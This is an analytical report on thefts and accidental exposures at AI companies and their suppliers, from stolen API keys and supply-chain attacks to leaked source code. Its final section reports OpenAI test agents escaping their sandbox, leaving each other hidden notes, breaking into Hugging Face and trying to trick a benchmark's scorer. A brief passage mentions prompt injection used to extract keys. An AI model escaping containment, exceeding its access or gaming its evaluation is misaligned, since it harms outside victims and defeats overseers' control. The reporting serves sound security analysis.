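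The campaign also makes attribution harder. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals sustain campaigns that once needed many skilled operators. RAND's grid allows a rough inference from method to attacker, but that inference is weaker if a lone criminal can get the missing skills from AI. GTG-50020's campaign is better evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks than that it increases their sophistication, because all thirty attacks used the same trick and so required speed rather than new ideas.

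### Keys as stolen goods

Most thefts of AI access target models already on sale rather than unreleased ones. A stolen API key lets the thief use a model for free and helps hide them, because the activity appears in the AI company's records as the customer's. The thief can also sell keys they don't need.

Anthropic suspects that several groups of thieves are affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. It bases this on their similar methods and aims, though the groups used their own tools. One French-speaking operator ran a system on ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The system tested these and sent the ones that worked to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected GitHub access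 tokens. Most of the operator's confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two systems.

The affiliates also took AI keys during those break-ins. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. The operators also took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. The evidence for this theft is better than for the terabyte Lapsus$ claimed to have taken, and it suggests that the size of a model's weights alone will not protect them at a company that fails to watch its outgoing traffic.

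Stolen keys reach buyers through brokers and discount resellers, who switch from key to key as the credit runs out or the owners notice. Buyers can also be victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins, which it then sold to other resellers. Some thieves use the keys themselves. A hacktivist campaign against European political organisations ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, which a purpose-built scanner had found in publicly available software packages.

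In every case involving the ShinyHunters affiliates, the AI keys came from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says the thieves did not compromise its own systems. A key stolen from a retailer's server gives access to an AI company's service, but the company breached is the retailer. Such a theft counts as a breach of an AI company when the customer is itself one, as with GTG-50020's evaluation vendor. Several attackers also used prompt injection to extract keys from services that resell or repackage other firms' models, and those thefts count too. They went through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many models.

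### Money, attention and access

Lapsus$ stole files and threatened to publish them, which suggests extortion, but the group was not very good at it. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group, though it could not rule out secret payments. Other experts said that some victims had paid. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, leaked chats indicated that the group's teenage leader cared little about the money and was obsessed with collecting and leaking source code. The board also heard that the group was motivated by notoriety and amusement, which would explain why it polled its online followers on whom to attack next.

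Jubair's later career shows that companies should take little comfort when an attacker seems to want only attention. American prosecutors charged him in September 2025 as an alleged core member of Scattered Spider, a group blamed for at least $115 million in ransom payments, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). In 2026 he pleaded guilty in Britain to an attack on London's transport authority that cost £29 million, and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Sentenced to Jail in UK*.

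Curiosity might also explain the OpenAI intrusion, if the executives were right about the hacker, but no published evidence shows what the person wanted. GTG-50020 may have wanted an unreleased model as a better hacking tool or as something rare to sell. Copying a model's weights was not the stated aim in any of these cases. That makes sense for a criminal who wants a quick return, because a stolen key works at once, whereas stolen weights need a willing buyer and expensive hardware to run them. Criminals would have more reason to steal weights if developers would pay large ransoms to keep them private.

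These motives also affect which thefts become known. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and Lapsus$ boasted to tens of thousands of followers. A thief who resells keys earns more the longer the owner doesn't notice, and someone who reads a private forum out of curiosity has no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic could watch GTG-50020 because the operator ran the attacks on Claude.

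## What has been lost through suppliers, model hubs and hosting services?

The evaluation vendor that GTG-50020 robbed held keys to several companies' models because it needed them to do its work. Many suppliers hold something valuable for the same reason, and a thief can steal it from them without entering the AI company's own network.

The data a supplier holds depends on the service it provides. A data-labelling firm has to tell its workers what a good answer looks like, so its instructions may reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. An analytics service collects details about the people who use a company's website. Model hubs store private models as well as public ones. Hosting services, also called inference providers, run models for other companies and ordinarily receive every prompt in readable form. An open-source library, free code that programmers build into their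 own software, is an unusual supplier because it runs inside the company's systems and can usually read whatever the surrounding program can.

A frontier developer such as OpenAI sells access to its own models, so it has little to lose when someone steals from a small host that serves models anyone can download. It faces a bigger risk from the firms that label its data and from the open-source code that it and thousands of other companies use.

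### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed a data breach and linked it to an attack on LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many companies' models. The breach reportedly helped outsiders find Anthropic's Mythos model.

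According to the security company Halborn, the attackers who reached Mercor first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and from there inserted malicious code into LiteLLM. Halborn does not explain how they got from one to the other. Scanners often run automatically whenever a project builds a new version, close to the passwords needed to publish it, so the attackers may have obtained those passwords through Trivy. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) dates the LiteLLM attack to March and gives a different method, dependency confusion, in which attackers publish a package that a company's tools mistake for one of its own. How the attack began is therefore uncertain, but Mercor confirmed the link to LiteLLM.

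LiteLLM is a good target for credential thieves. Microsoft (2026), analysing a separate attack on the software, explains that a LiteLLM server may hold the keys to every AI service it connects to, its own master keys and database connection details. The library is usually downloaded millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk. A group called TeamPCP planted the code that collected credentials. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but Mercor still described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

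It is less clear how thieves got from the stolen credentials to Mercor's files. Halborn says the malware supplied logins for Mercor's systems. A gang using the name Lapsus$ later claimed to have the data, and Nolan could not establish how the gang got it. TeamPCP may have passed the credentials to the gang, since researchers at the security firm Wiz think the two groups had begun to work together, and TeamPCP had publicly said it wanted extortion groups as partners.

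Mercor confirmed the breach, its connection to LiteLLM and the hiring of outside investigators, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. The gang claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had real Mercor data, but they don't show how much. In 2022, Lapsus$ appears to have published only a fraction of what it claimed to have taken from Nvidia, and the 2026 gang may not be the same people, since anyone can adopt a well-known name. Four terabytes would also matter less if most of it was video, which takes up far more space than text.

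The most important question for AI developers is whether the thieves got information about their research. According to Nolan, reports that they had taken customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. Halborn states as fact, without giving evidence, that they stole detailed records of how OpenAI chooses training data, how Meta builds reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and how Anthropic applies safety labels to AI output. It also suggests that attackers might have access to the source code of Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that nobody breached its core networks. If the claims about training methods are true, Mercor's breach probably harmed frontier developers more than any other supplier incident described here, because their rivals could learn from the records without repeating the experiments.

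The Mythos incident is the best evidence that Mercor's data helped anyone reach a developer's models. Halborn says the stolen files showed how Anthropic named its tools, and that outsiders used this to work out where to find the model. They reportedly got in with a contractor's credentials.

Mercor's contractors may have lost more than its customers did. Halborn lists passport scans, Social Security numbers and video interviews among the stolen material. The theft could also put developers at risk, because a malicious person could more easily get a job at one of their vendors by using a stolen passport scan and imitating its owner's recorded interview.

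Other victims of the LiteLLM attack may still come to light. Nolan compares the attack to a 2023 campaign in which the Cl0p ransomware gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations holding data on nearly 100 million people. Extortion attempts went on for months. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, says some poisoned packages also infect whatever the developer builds next and steal credentials from each system along the way. Deleting a poisoned package does not cancel the credentials it has already stolen, and Unit 42 warns that those taken in two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers of AI access for years.

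### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customers

The theft at Mixpanel in November 2025 took less sensitive data, and OpenAI, a Mixpanel customer, has given a much clearer account of it. Mixpanel records how people use websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where developers manage their use of its API. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

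Knutsson, in *Third-party breach exposes ChatGPT account details*, adds that Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing attack on 8 November. He criticises Mixpanel for taking more than two weeks to tell OpenAI, but OpenAI's notice gives 25 November only as the date it received the dataset, so OpenAI may have known of the investigation earlier.

The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user and organisation IDs. It contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. The main danger is phishing, because a fake billing alert is more convincing when it includes the customer's real organisation ID. OpenAI at first described the affected people as API users. On 19 December it clarified that the data also covered some ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site, though it said it had notified them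 all at the time.

OpenAI correctly stressed that this was "not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but the people affected had given their details to OpenAI, and most had probably never heard of Mixpanel. OpenAI also had some control over what was lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users* cites the security company OX Security, which noted that most websites choose what Mixpanel collects. A company can learn which pages its customers visit without sending their names and email addresses to a supplier. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel, begun wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for them. The attacker is unknown, as OpenAI has not named one.

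### Stored models and stored keys

A single password to a model hub can expose more valuable material. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading AI companies and found that one had left Hugging Face tokens in a deleted copy of a code repository. The tokens gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz's research does not show that a thief used them, but anyone who had found them first could have copied the models without accessing the company's own servers. Attackers can also break into a hub itself, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026.

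Suppliers that only store keys are targets too. Braintrust, which companies use to evaluate their AI products, warned customers after an intrusion that thieves might have taken their stored keys. In a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, the company confirmed harm to one customer and said that three more had reported suspicious spikes in AI usage. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the stored keys probably belonged to companies such as Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe. That is an outsider's estimate of who was at risk and doesn't show that those companies were harmed.

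### Fireworks AI and Notion

Fireworks AI, a hosting company with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026 and discovered the first on 6 October. A well-known criminal group, which Fireworks did not name, had stolen billing information and credentials from a limited number of customer accounts, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and that often include keys.

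The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, and the next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program. They took internal data, invoices, payment history, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data. It isn't clear whether the same group was behind both breaches. Fireworks thinks the attackers were after money and may have wanted to sell access to AI models, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*.

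Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run open models and to sort its customers' AI requests into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The thieves obtained chat transcripts connected to Insights. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the records were not directly linked to a particular account. But the transcripts contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in.

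Notion first heard from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines. At first, the intruders were believed to have seen only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer records, and the companies settled the list of stolen data on 8 November. The correction suggests that real conversations were stored where people expected only test data. Notion could not have secured the cloud provider's systems, and may not have known which provider Fireworks used. But it chose which text to send, and could have removed recognisable passwords first and asked Fireworks to delete the transcripts after sorting.

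Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", the hijacking of companies' paid access to AI models. Google's security teams reported fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. They also found that some groups only break in, then pass the access to others who resell it. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ may have divided the work similarly at Mercor.

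### Two million bait prompts

Fireworks discovered its intruders itself, but three other hosts learned of theirs from HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services. Each secret went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so when someone used a secret, Moore knew which request it had come from.

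At least three hosts showed signs of a break-in, the earliest from mid-July. In the largest theft, an attacker took a couple of hundred fake keys to Amazon's cloud service during a few short windows in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief copied every request Dragos sent in those windows, including some that the host had rejected before a model ran, so Moore inferred that the copying happened where requests first arrived. The thief tested some keys within hours, searched for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. The same attacker appears to have been inside two of the hosts, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

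Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts as well. This is a strong inference, because a thief who took every bait request in a given period is unlikely to have skipped the ordinary traffic.

In response to the discovery, OpenRouter, which forwards developers' requests to a pool of hosts, removed three of them. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (the connections through which hosts offer particular models) from Zero Data Retention, a setting under which hosts are not supposed to store prompts. It said its own systems had not been breached.

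The evidence suggests that the three hosts OpenRouter removed were not the same three in which Dragos had found intruders. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed hosts as Together AI, Phala and Novita. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which relays the technology site BleepingComputer, gives the same names. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them.

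The hosts' explanations differ. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July. Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said it had misconfigured its routing, so that from 28 May to 11 November it sent some requests to the model maker MiniMax instead of processing them itself. Phala's dates fit the late-October theft, but Novita's account does not fit an intrusion. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models after an incident involving a third party, so it may have been one of the three that Dragos found. Only the Together AI and Phala incidents can be listed as intrusions with any confidence, and the intruders are unknown in both cases.

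Some of the prompts reached strangers without hacking. On a marketplace for AI access, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and switched on logging, which let them read what customers sent. One person in France manually tried to log in to the servers with passwords from two prompts. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. Some of those prompts had gone to American hosts that resold the lab's models. A link from one prompt later appeared in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. This is evidence that a company read data its customers had asked it not to keep, but not of an intrusion or of involvement by the Chinese government.

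A separate study covered by Help Net Security tested 428 routers, services that pass requests on to AI models. Nine inserted malicious code into the commands that models sent back to users' computers, and 17 of the 400 free ones used planted Amazon keys. A request can pass through several routers, but the customer sees only the first.

### What a developer could have controlled

Intruders who broke directly into AI companies got internal material, such as Nvidia's source code and the discussions on OpenAI's staff forum. Suppliers mostly lost customers' details, prompts and keys. Mercor is the only supplier that may have lost a frontier developer's research methods, and this is unconfirmed. No supplier has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights in these cases, although Fireworks' term "AI-related data" could cover models that its customers had adapted.

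Part of this difference may come from what companies choose to announce. OpenAI kept the forum break-in quiet because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, according to The Independent's *Hackers broke into ChatGPT creator OpenAI, report claims*. After the thefts at Mixpanel and Fireworks, OpenAI and Notion had customers to warn. A supplier that lost only a developer's research notes could tell the developer privately, so such losses are probably more common than the public record shows.

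Developers had little control over how the thieves got in. If Halborn is right about Trivy, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were relying on a scanner used by the maintainers of a library their contractor used, and none of them could realistically have inspected it. They also depended on the supplier to notice the theft and report it promptly. A promise not to store prompts would not have helped against the October theft, because the thief copied them as the requests arrived.

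Developers had more control over what the thieves found than over their suppliers' security. Anthropic could not secure Mercor's network, for example, but it could decide what a contractor's login gave access to. A developer can give a labelling firm only the instructions for the current task, under project names that reveal nothing about its other systems. It can also limit each supplier's key to one model and a fixed budget, and cancel the key when the work ends.

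A developer can also test its suppliers without their cooperation. OpenRouter has said it will keep using Dragos's bait prompts to check whether hosts leak or forward requests. A developer could test labelling firms the same way, by planting a different fake login in the files it sends to each one and watching for attempts to use it.

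## What have AI companies exposed by mistake?

The outsider who downloaded Together AI's stored prompts used a credential that an AI coding agent had exposed on GitHub. But most known exposures at AI companies don't lead to a proven theft. The company usually learns of its mistake from a security researcher or a journalist, fixes it, and may never find out who else accessed the exposed material.

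### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub for downloading their free image-recognition models. In June 2023 the security company Wiz found that the link also opened 38 terabytes of private files in the same storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

Microsoft's researchers needed to let strangers read a few model files, but the link they shared gave full control of an entire storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Normally, only someone who holds a private account's key can open it. To share files without handing over the key, the owner can create a SAS (shared access signature) token, a web address that contains the permissions and is signed with the key. The owner chooses whether the link covers one file or the whole account, what its holder may do there, and when it expires.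 Azure then accepts the link from anyone who has it.

This kind of link is hard for an administrator to notice. The owner's browser creates it, so Azure has no record of it and the account still looks private. Cancelling one link requires changing the account's key, which also disables every other link signed with that key.

The link appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Because of the extension, the account was open for almost three years instead of less than fifteen months.

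The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Visitors had full control, so they could also change or delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when a program loads it, so an attacker could have hidden malware in files that Microsoft was telling people to download. Wiz reported no sign that anyone had done so.

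Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure but described it more narrowly, mentioning the backups and messages of two former employees. It said the mistake exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It gave no total size, so the 38 terabytes is Wiz's figure. The passwords Wiz found are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim about other services, unless the passwords no longer worked, which is plausible because the employees had left.

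Microsoft also disclosed that its own scanner, which rechecks all the company's public repositories, had found this link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause and now also looks for links that grant too much access or last too long.

### DeepSeek's open database

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and became famous within days. Its popularity led Wiz to examine its security, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. On 29 January Wiz announced that it had found "within minutes" a DeepSeek database that anyone could open over the internet without a password.

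The researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for open ports (a server's numbered entry points) other than the two that websites normally use. Two of these led to a database with a web page for running queries, and one short query listed all its tables. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats, API keys in plain text and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

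One request to a chatbot can produce several log entries, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz did not say how many people's chats the table contained. It said an attacker might have been able to read passwords and files from the server itself, depending on the database's settings, but it chose not to test this.

Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz sent its warning to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find and received no reply, but that the database was closed within half an hour. DeepSeek had not answered requests for comment when the news site CTech covered the story, so the evidence for the exposure is Wiz's own account, supported by how quickly the database was closed after the warning.

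### ChatGPT's misdirected records

In March 2023, a software fault at OpenAI showed some users' details to other users. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache and requested it over a shared pool of connections, each of which returned answers in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data and caused an error, but when the type matched, one user could see another's information.

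On 20 March, a bug in redis-py, an open-source library, exposed some ChatGPT users' data to other users. OpenAI triggered the bug at 1 a.m. Pacific time with a change to its own server that caused a surge of cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. Others may have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and last four card digits. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day.

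The payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window may have been visible to strangers. OpenAI believes that strangers actually saw very few, because someone had to open a wrongly addressed confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours. OpenAI couldn't rule out earlier cases but had confirmed none.

OpenAI compared several sources of data to identify the affected subscribers, then contacted them. It also supplied a patch for the library and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. That check would probably have contained the fault even if a different library had caused it.

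### Two publishing errors at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic published material by mistake twice in less than a week. In the first case, the software that runs its website made every file that staff uploaded public unless they marked it private, and anyone who knew how could request the files without logging in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files, based on a count by Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge.

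Most of the files appeared to be discarded banners, logos and images. But one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, according to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). Another gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives.

Fortune told Anthropic about the files on 26 March, and the company closed access the same day. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (content management system) and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model. Anthropic mostly lost the element of surprise, although the draft also gave people who hunt for unreleased models its name before the announcement. No one has publicly reported that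 the group that later gained access to Mythos used this information.

The second error, on 31 March, revealed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Before releasing such a tool, a company converts its code into a compact form that computers can run but people can barely read. A debugging file called a source map connects the compact form to the original. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry for software packages, with its source map included. The map gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

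Reports differ on how the map exposed the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, while the security company Trend Micro found the original code inside the map itself. Trend Micro also mentions a publicly accessible storage location, which would be a second mistake, because a pointer to a locked archive would have been useless. It attributes the map's release to a build tool that creates source maps by default and an exclusion list that omitted them. Both of Anthropic's March errors thus involved systems that published everything by default unless someone had excluded it.

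Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to stop the file, which is little better. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

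The exposed Claude Code source code showed how Anthropic's software directs the model, gives it tools and limits what it does. It included no model weights, customer data or credentials. Competitors could already have learned some of how the software works, because outside developers had reverse-engineered it. The code also revealed product plans, which Axios considered the newer disclosure. It contained dozens of switches for unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

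Anthropic withdrew the version and sent copyright notices to GitHub, where people had copied the code within hours. GitHub at first applied the notices to about 8,100 repositories, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, citing PCMag. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies. The original notices had affected legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying this "was not intentional".

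Anthropic called the episode "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is fair if a breach means a break-in. But Verizon's test is confirmed disclosure, and the episode meets it because thousands of copies are public.

### Keys in public code

Programmers sometimes type a key into their code for convenience and then publish the code on GitHub. Deleting the key from the current version doesn't remove it from earlier versions or other people's copies, so the company has to cancel it.

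Krebs on Security's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an API key that gave access to internal models and stayed public for two months. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025) credits Philippe Caturegli with the discovery. He saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data, but he warned that the models had probably been trained on private data and might reveal details of work inside Musk's companies.

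In July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published another key by mistake. Krebs on Security reported that the key let anyone use more than four dozen xAI models. Better habits among xAI's own programmers would not have prevented this, but xAI could have limited the damage by giving each outside user a key that worked only for the models they needed.

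Wiz tried to measure how common such mistakes are. Its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, examined 50 leading private AI companies from a Forbes list and found "verified" secrets on GitHub from 65%. "Verified" normally means that someone has checked that a key works. SecurityWeek describes the figure as 65% of the companies with a GitHub presence, which must be correct because 65% of 50 is not a whole number.

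Wiz searched more thoroughly than most companies search their own code, looking in deleted copies, short shared snippets, logs, and the personal repositories of staff and contributors. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members had exposed secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had exposed none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. A company that checks only its official repositories would miss some of its exposed secrets.

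The 65% figure is a poor measure of how much harm the exposed keys could have done, because they included keys for the photo site Flickr as well as the Hugging Face tokens that gave access to one company's private models. The sample also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because it covers only private companies.

### Did anyone take the material?

Outsiders certainly obtained Claude Code's source, because they posted it. In the Microsoft and DeepSeek cases, the only outsiders known to have accessed the exposed data are the Wiz researchers who reported the exposures.

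The records that could identify other visitors may not exist. Azure customers have to switch on detailed logging for each storage account, and they pay extra for it. By default Azure keeps only summary statistics, for up to 93 days, and Microsoft's link was open for almost three years. Microsoft did not say whether it had detailed logs or whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. At DeepSeek, a visitor with full control of the database could presumably have deleted entries.

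The people who report exposures are also not typical of those who find them. Wiz sells products that detect open storage and exposed keys, and its article on Microsoft tells customers which of them would catch such a link. This gives Wiz a reason to examine famous companies and to stress the dangers its products address, though it doesn't make the findings false, and Microsoft confirmed its own case. After the DeepSeek discovery, Wiz argued that the real dangers in AI security often come from basic risks, while much of the attention goes to "futuristic threats". Its search could not have tested that comparison, because scanning for open databases doesn't detect bribed employees or spies with stolen passwords.

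A thief who found the same database would have had no reason to tell DeepSeek. The Jerusalem Post quotes Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, as saying that the database was "so simple to find" that Wiz believed others had found it too. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Wiz found it within minutes. Companies that make such mistakes may also keep quiet about them unless the law requires a report.

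The Microsoft and DeepSeek cases therefore count as confirmed or well-supported mistakes, but not as thefts. They may still have caused harm, because a criminal or an intelligence service could have copied everything without leaving a public trace. Undetected access is probably becoming more likely. Nolan notes that AI coding tools can now crawl public files automatically and spot naming patterns that a person would miss, so finding a forgotten folder takes less skill than it did when Microsoft's link went unnoticed.

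## What do break-ins by AI agents and security researchers add to the record?

Wiz's researchers found material that companies had made public by mistake, whereas two other groups broke in during July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face, and less than two weeks later a team of security researchers got into the accounts of OpenAI employees. No insider, criminal or state carried out either break-in.

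### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own by running commands and reacting to the results. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to see the most the agents could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

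The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software, and reached the internet on 8 July. They got into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised the production systems that serve its users.

They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some users' private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which first announced the break-in on 16 July, mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still assessing the damage, and OpenAI published the fuller list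 six weeks later.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. This matters more to outsiders than the stolen files, because programmers download those models and run them on their own machines. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached production.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort alerts. The company could tell that an AI system was running the attack but not which model, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced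 two of them. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. It might have taken longer, because the investigation began with an alert about a separate episode in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own machines.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists as missed chances. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving notes for one another in the package service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a different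 flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' notes.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents using the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the count leaves out activity in May and June.

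The seven hundred agents were copies of two models, so they are not comparable to seven hundred hackers. Each worked on its own exercise, and they shared what they found. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from Hugging Face's own analysis that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. The agents succeeded largely because they could keep trying after failures.

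### Who is the actor when nobody intended the attack?

No human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, but it had made those actions much more likely. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had deliberately removed the models' guardrails and given them a hacking test, so the models did not choose their own goal.

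It is less clear why the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Early accounts said they were looking for the test answers, which Hugging Face stored. Greenblatt (2026) wrote, in a summary with the same title as the full investigation, that the agents had found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. On either account, they were trying to get a high score, and nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face's files.

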